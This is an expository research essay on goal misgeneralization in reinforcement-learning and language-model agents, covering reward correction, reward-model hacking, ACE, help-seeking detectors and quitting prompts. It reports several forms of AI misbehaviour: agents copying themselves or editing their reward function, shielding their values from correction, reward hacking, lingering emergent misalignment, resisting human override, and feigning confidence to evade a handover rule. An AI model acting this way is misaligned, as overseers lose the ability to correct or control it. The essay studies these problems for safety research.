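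Turner sees the result as support for the view that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. A commenter on the post objects that training favors the easiest way to produce the rewarded text, which could differ from the computation that originally produced it. On either view, the score alone doesn't determine what the policy learns.

### Correction by later reward

The discussion so far assumes that the policy stops learning before it is deployed. An agent that keeps learning could discover its mistake. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose agents that learn mainly from their own experience. Rewards would come from measurable signals such as heart rate or exam results, and user feedback would adjust how the reward function combined them, to correct any misalignment.

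Steven Byrnes's *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) discusses agents of this kind that plan ahead. Such an agent usually judges a plan by its learned value function, because the real reward arrives only after it acts. Training makes the value function approximate the reward, but the two diverge in unfamiliar situations, which an inventive planner will often encounter. After the agent carries out a plan, the reward corrects the value function for next time.

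In many cases this correction should work. Suppose that the river agent values the detour at 8 and the coin on the near bank at 0, and that the designer's reward is correct. Each time it takes the detour, it receives −2 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward that figure. After n trips, the estimate is

−2 + 10 × 0.9ⁿ

This falls below 0 after 16 trips. The agent then has reason to try the coin and learns that it is worth 10. The designer would have lost 16 trips to goal misgeneralization, which may be acceptable when only a coin is at stake.

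Correcting an agent after its first mistake comes too late if that mistake is irreversible. Byrnes gives the examples of an agent that plans to copy itself to another computer or to edit its own reward function. The reward must also be right in the new situation, which Byrnes doubts for the signals that Silver and Sutton suggest. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, and further learning would only reinforce the plan.

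An agent may also avoid the experience that would correct it. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their brains would find the drug rewarding, but their learned values lead them to avoid it, so those values never change. Some also take medication that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. Most of us are glad when people do this, but an AI system's designer would be in the reward system's position, unable to correct values that the agent was protecting.

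*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, builds something similar into an agent on purpose. The agent treats each new experience as a possible modification of itself, and forecasts how training would go with and without it. This is meant to let the agent improve without learning to exploit a faulty reward. The mechanism protects good values from bad rewards, but it could also stop good rewards from correcting bad values, so designers have to decide whether they trust the agent's current values more than its future rewards.

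Evidence suggests that further training often corrects a policy only partly. The maze agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard tests for misalignment afterwards, but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt contained code-related cues, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

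Mixing good data with bad from the start had a similar result. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 22.3% of the time when asked for that format. These models learned from examples, whereas an agent that kept learning from reward might eventually be corrected there too if it regularly met code-related requests at deployment. Until it met them, its developers might believe that the problem had gone.

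### Moving the problem into the reward model

Even if pessimism works best in a planner, choosing a planner over a trained policy doesn't necessarily avoid misgeneralization, because the planner's reward model is usually a learned network too and can misgeneralize for the same reasons. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* considers a case in which the designers have a perfect reward signal and the agent has no separate goal. The signal takes too many resources to use throughout training, so the designers train a reward model to imitate it. The model is wrong about some situations outside its training data, and the agent may seek out those situations.

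The river example has the same weakness. A reward model trained only on the training episodes could not distinguish a reward for getting the coin from a reward for reaching the far end. If its inductive bias favored the far end, a planner using it would leave the coin on the near bank, just as a misgeneralizing policy would. Training ten such models and taking the lowest score would help only if at least one had learned to value the coin. In an actual experiment, the CoinRun critic learned from correct rewards to value a wall.

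An explicit reward model doesn't remove the ambiguity, but it lets designers address it directly. They can query the model about a coin on the near bank without running the agent, compare it with other models that fit the same data, and add a candidate they had overlooked. Any change takes effect in the next plan. With an end-to-end policy, they have to infer the goal from behavior and then retrain the policy, and retraining may leave traces of the old goal.

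This advantage exists only if the explicit model actually selects the actions. A language model can state a goal without acting on it. After the 164 conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' Charter model still recited and endorsed the Charter about as readily as before, although it now mostly chose profit. In their experiment with reinforcement learning and written reasoning, models often used the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then made the profitable choice anyway. Making the Charter more cautious would have changed the text these models quoted, but not necessarily their choices.

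## Keeping several candidate goals open and asking for help

To be cautious about its own goal, a trained system would need at least two candidate goals that fit its training data, a way to detect when they call for different behavior, and a safe response when they do. It could hedge between the goals, but asking is often better if somebody who knows the intended goal is available.

### What a question is worth

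In the river example, the coin is on the near bank at deployment, and the agent doesn't know whether its goal is the coin or the far end. Suppose it can ask the designer, which subtracts 1 from its reward. If the goal is the coin, it then picks up the coin and earns 10 − 1 = 9. If the goal is the far end, it takes the detour and earns 8 − 1 = 7.

| Plan | Value if the goal is the coin | Value if the goal is the far end | Worst case |
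|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the coin | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the detour | −2 | 8 | −2 |
| Hedge by choosing each half the time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Asking guarantees 7, compared with 4 for hedging, and is better as long as the penalty for a question is less than 4. Asking can be better even if the designer sometimes gives the wrong answer. If that happens with probability e, the worst case is 7 − 8e, which is above 4 as long as e is below 0.375.

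An agent that maximizes its average return asks less readily. If it assigns probability p to the coin goal and asking carries a penalty of 1, asking is worthwhile only if p is between about 0.08 and 0.875. An agent that is nearly certain of its goal therefore doesn't ask, even if it is wrong.

### Separating the goals with unlabeled scenes

The CoinRun agent had no list of candidate goals. In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to supply one with ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which belongs to the company Aligned AI.

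The agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it received no rewards. It moved mainly to the right and saved images from the first 50 steps. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two reward functions that fit the training data. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin.

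ACE is proprietary, but Armstrong and colleagues describe the general principle, which is to learn several different explanations of the same data. They cite a published method, DivDis, which trains one network with several outputs. All the outputs must fit the labeled data, but training penalizes them if their predictions on unlabeled data depend on one another. The outputs have to agree on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin and the end wall appear together, but they can differ on the new levels, which show one without the other.

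A person then looked at one typical image for each reward function and picked the image that showed success. The agent used this single bit of information to choose its reward function, then trained with it for 100,000 steps in the new levels. A "prudent" version received no human answer and maximized the average of the two functions. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in randomized levels.

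| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The standard agent did barely better than always moving right, and Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to its skill at avoiding obstacles. The ACE agent went back for coins it had passed, so its goal had changed, but it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The prudent agent tried to achieve both goals. This is easier in CoinRun, where the coin is often on the way to the end, than at the river, where the two goals are on opposite banks.

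These results come from the method's own developers, since Armstrong and one of the other authors work at Aligned AI, and outsiders can't easily check a proprietary algorithm. ACE also needs images of situations that distinguish the candidate goals, and time to practice in them, so it can't protect an agent the first time such a situation arises.

### Detecting that something has changed

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way, then tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent saw no levels of this kind before the test. At each step, a detector checked whether the situation was unfamiliar. If it was, an expert chose the move. The expert was a second agent that had trained on levels of the new kind.

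Five of the detectors measured how undecided the agent was, for example by the probability of its most likely action. Two others used Deep-SVDD, a method that fits the smallest possible sphere around a representation of the training data and flags anything far from its center. One took the screen image as input, and the other took the agent's internal representation of it.

Trinh and colleagues recorded the share of steps on which the agent asked for help, and compared detectors at equal shares. They did not subtract a penalty for asking from the reward, because the value of an expert's time varies greatly between applications.

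Every detector did better than the agent alone. But asking for help at random did significantly better than the five measures of indecision, and about as well as Deep-SVDD. The measures of indecision rarely triggered a request when the agent met a coin in the middle of a level. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin. Random requests probably helped because they brought in the expert earlier.

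To find out how well a detector could do, the researchers trained two on the new levels, which would be unrealistic in most applications. Both did far better than the others. The one given the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's representation doesn't include the coin. If they are right, no detector that relies on this representation can detect that the coin has moved.

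### Why a familiar-looking scene can be misleading

A detector that sees the whole screen may still miss a moved coin, because it measures how much a scene differs from the training data. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels, while the background, ground and monsters already vary from level to level. A level with an entirely new background would differ much more from the training data, even if the best moves were the same for both goals.

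The important change is that going to the wall no longer gets the agent the coin. To detect this directly, a system would have to compare which actions would serve each candidate goal. ACE's two reward functions make that comparison possible. An ensemble of policies does too, but only if its members have learned different goals.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports results from a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. One of the two best methods asked for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other asked with the same small probability q at every step, regardless of the scene. Deep-SVDD and an ensemble did not beat a baseline that randomly decided at the start of each level whether to hand over control.

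The second rule is in effect based on time spent. The probability that the expert has taken over by step t is

1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

With q = 0.01, the chance that the agent has received help is 39% after 50 steps and over 99% after 500. An agent that runs into the coin early often finishes by itself, while one stuck at the wall almost always gets help. Apart from the permanent handover, this rule is the same as the random baseline in the 2024 experiments.

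Plaut warns that the rule works only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun. In the river example, the episode ends with a return of −2 once the agent has taken the detour, so help that arrives after a long delay is useless.

Detectors have trouble in other environments too. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control to an expert across 19 environments. No method was consistently best, and a substantial gap remained between their results and the best possible ones. For each step under the expert's control, the benchmark deducts α times the expert's average reward per step, where α is between 0 and 1. If the expert earns a reward of 10 in 100 steps and α is 0.5, the deduction for 20 steps of help is 1. The benchmark covers unfamiliar conditions in general, so its results also reflect ordinary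 lack of skill.

### A guarantee for agents that ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that under certain conditions an agent can learn to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as a mentor while asking less and less often. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. In their model, μₜ(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x at step t. Multiplying these probabilities over all T steps gives the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. The agent never observes the probabilities. It learns only by asking the mentor, who then shows what to do. The proof makes three main assumptions:

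- A mentor with a fixed policy m answers whenever the agent asks. The mentor may be imperfect, but the guarantee is then only as good as the mentor.
- Experience carries over between similar situations, which the paper calls local generalization. Formally, |μₜ(x, m(x)) − μₜ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for some constant L, so copying what the mentor did in a nearby situation x′ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x.
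- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the standard theory of online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic.

The agent keeps a weight for every policy in a finite approximation of this class, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It usually follows a policy drawn according to the weights. It occasionally asks the mentor for help at random, and always asks if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the policy proposes.

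As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero. Without the assumption of a learnable class, this is impossible, and in the worst case any agent whose rate of asking approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The agent may take a very long time to become independent. If each situation is described in n dimensions, the bound on the share of steps spent asking for help shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the total number of steps. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1 and more than 4 trillion times as many when n is 10.

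*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to MDPs with infinitely many states and irreversible actions, where the agent must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. The paper illustrates the need for a mentor with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Trial and error is useless because the agent can't undo its first choice, but a competent mentor can show it the right action.

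These agents need a suitable measure of similarity, rather than the set of world-models needed by the agent that Cohen and Hutter paired with a mentor. Two CoinRun levels that differ only in the coin's position are almost identical as images, yet they can require opposite moves. For the guarantee to be useful there, the agent's measure of distance would have to give the coin's position great weight. Plaut concedes that it is unrealistic to require the algorithm to calculate such distances perfectly. The CoinRun experiments suggest that existing novelty detectors are a poor substitute.

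### Quitting when nobody can help

If no mentor is available, an agent may still be able to stop safely. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on 144 tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions are harmless but leave out something important. In one example, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a saved note, but the note contains two addresses.

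The researchers compared the ordinary prompt with two longer ones. The shorter of these only mentioned that the agent could quit, while the detailed one required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences for any available action, or if it needed more information to act safely. Another language model rated safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the detailed prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The prompt that only mentioned quitting raised safety by 0.17, and the researchers attribute this smaller gain to a "compulsion to act". In their Bitcoin example, an agent with that prompt notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway.

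The averages conceal large differences between models. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the detailed one.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit with the detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01, then 2.22 | 1.05, then 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89, then 1.87 | 1.16, then 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78, then 2.11 | 1.96, then 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, then 0.41 | 0.78, then 0.81 | 0% |

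Claude 4 Sonnet could quit most of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness partly because it had handled so many of them badly before. Every task was deliberately underspecified, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the prompt would make an agent abandon an ordinary task. Plaut adds that the experiment had no comparison prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement.

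When a question would be enough, asking is better than quitting, but language models are also poor judges of when to ask. Scale Labs tested frontier models on programming and database tasks with missing or contradictory information that became apparent only during the work. When the models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, none recovered more than a fraction of its performance with full information. Some didn't detect the problem, while others detected their own uncertainty but still made mistakes. Asking can also misgeneralize, as when Gopher asked needless questions about arithmetic.

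In ToolEmu, the agent could find out what was unclear by reading the request and using its tools. But a model that has learned the wrong goal in training might find nothing unclear in the request.

### An agent that is already sure of its goal

An agent with a settled wrong goal has no reason to ask for help. Suppose the river agent wants only to reach the far end, which is worth 8 by the detour. If it asks and obeys, the designer will direct it to the coin. That is worth 0 to the agent, minus 1 for the question, so asking leaves it 9 worse off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues similarly that whatever goal an agent has actually acquired gives it an incentive to resist human override, even if the intended goal was harmless.

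Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably hide its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. Plaut proposes making help-seeking part of training and designing agents to be uncertain about their objective, which gives them a reason to ask. This can work for a planner whose explicit set of candidate goals includes both river goals. Training can't determine which is right, so the planner asks if it started out uncertain enough.

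It is harder to train such doubt into an end-to-end policy. In the original river training, a policy that is certain the goal is the far end gets as much reward as one that is unsure, and it doesn't lose any by asking for help. Designers could add other ambiguous tasks in which asking increases reward, but the policy might learn to ask only about ambiguities of that kind.

Another option is to have a separate rule, rather than the policy, decide when the expert takes over. In the CoinRun experiments, the expert's help under such a rule improved the results even though the agent had settled on a wrong goal. This approach depends on the agent being unable to influence the rule. A more capable agent that understood the rule could feign confidence, or reach its own goal before the expert took control.
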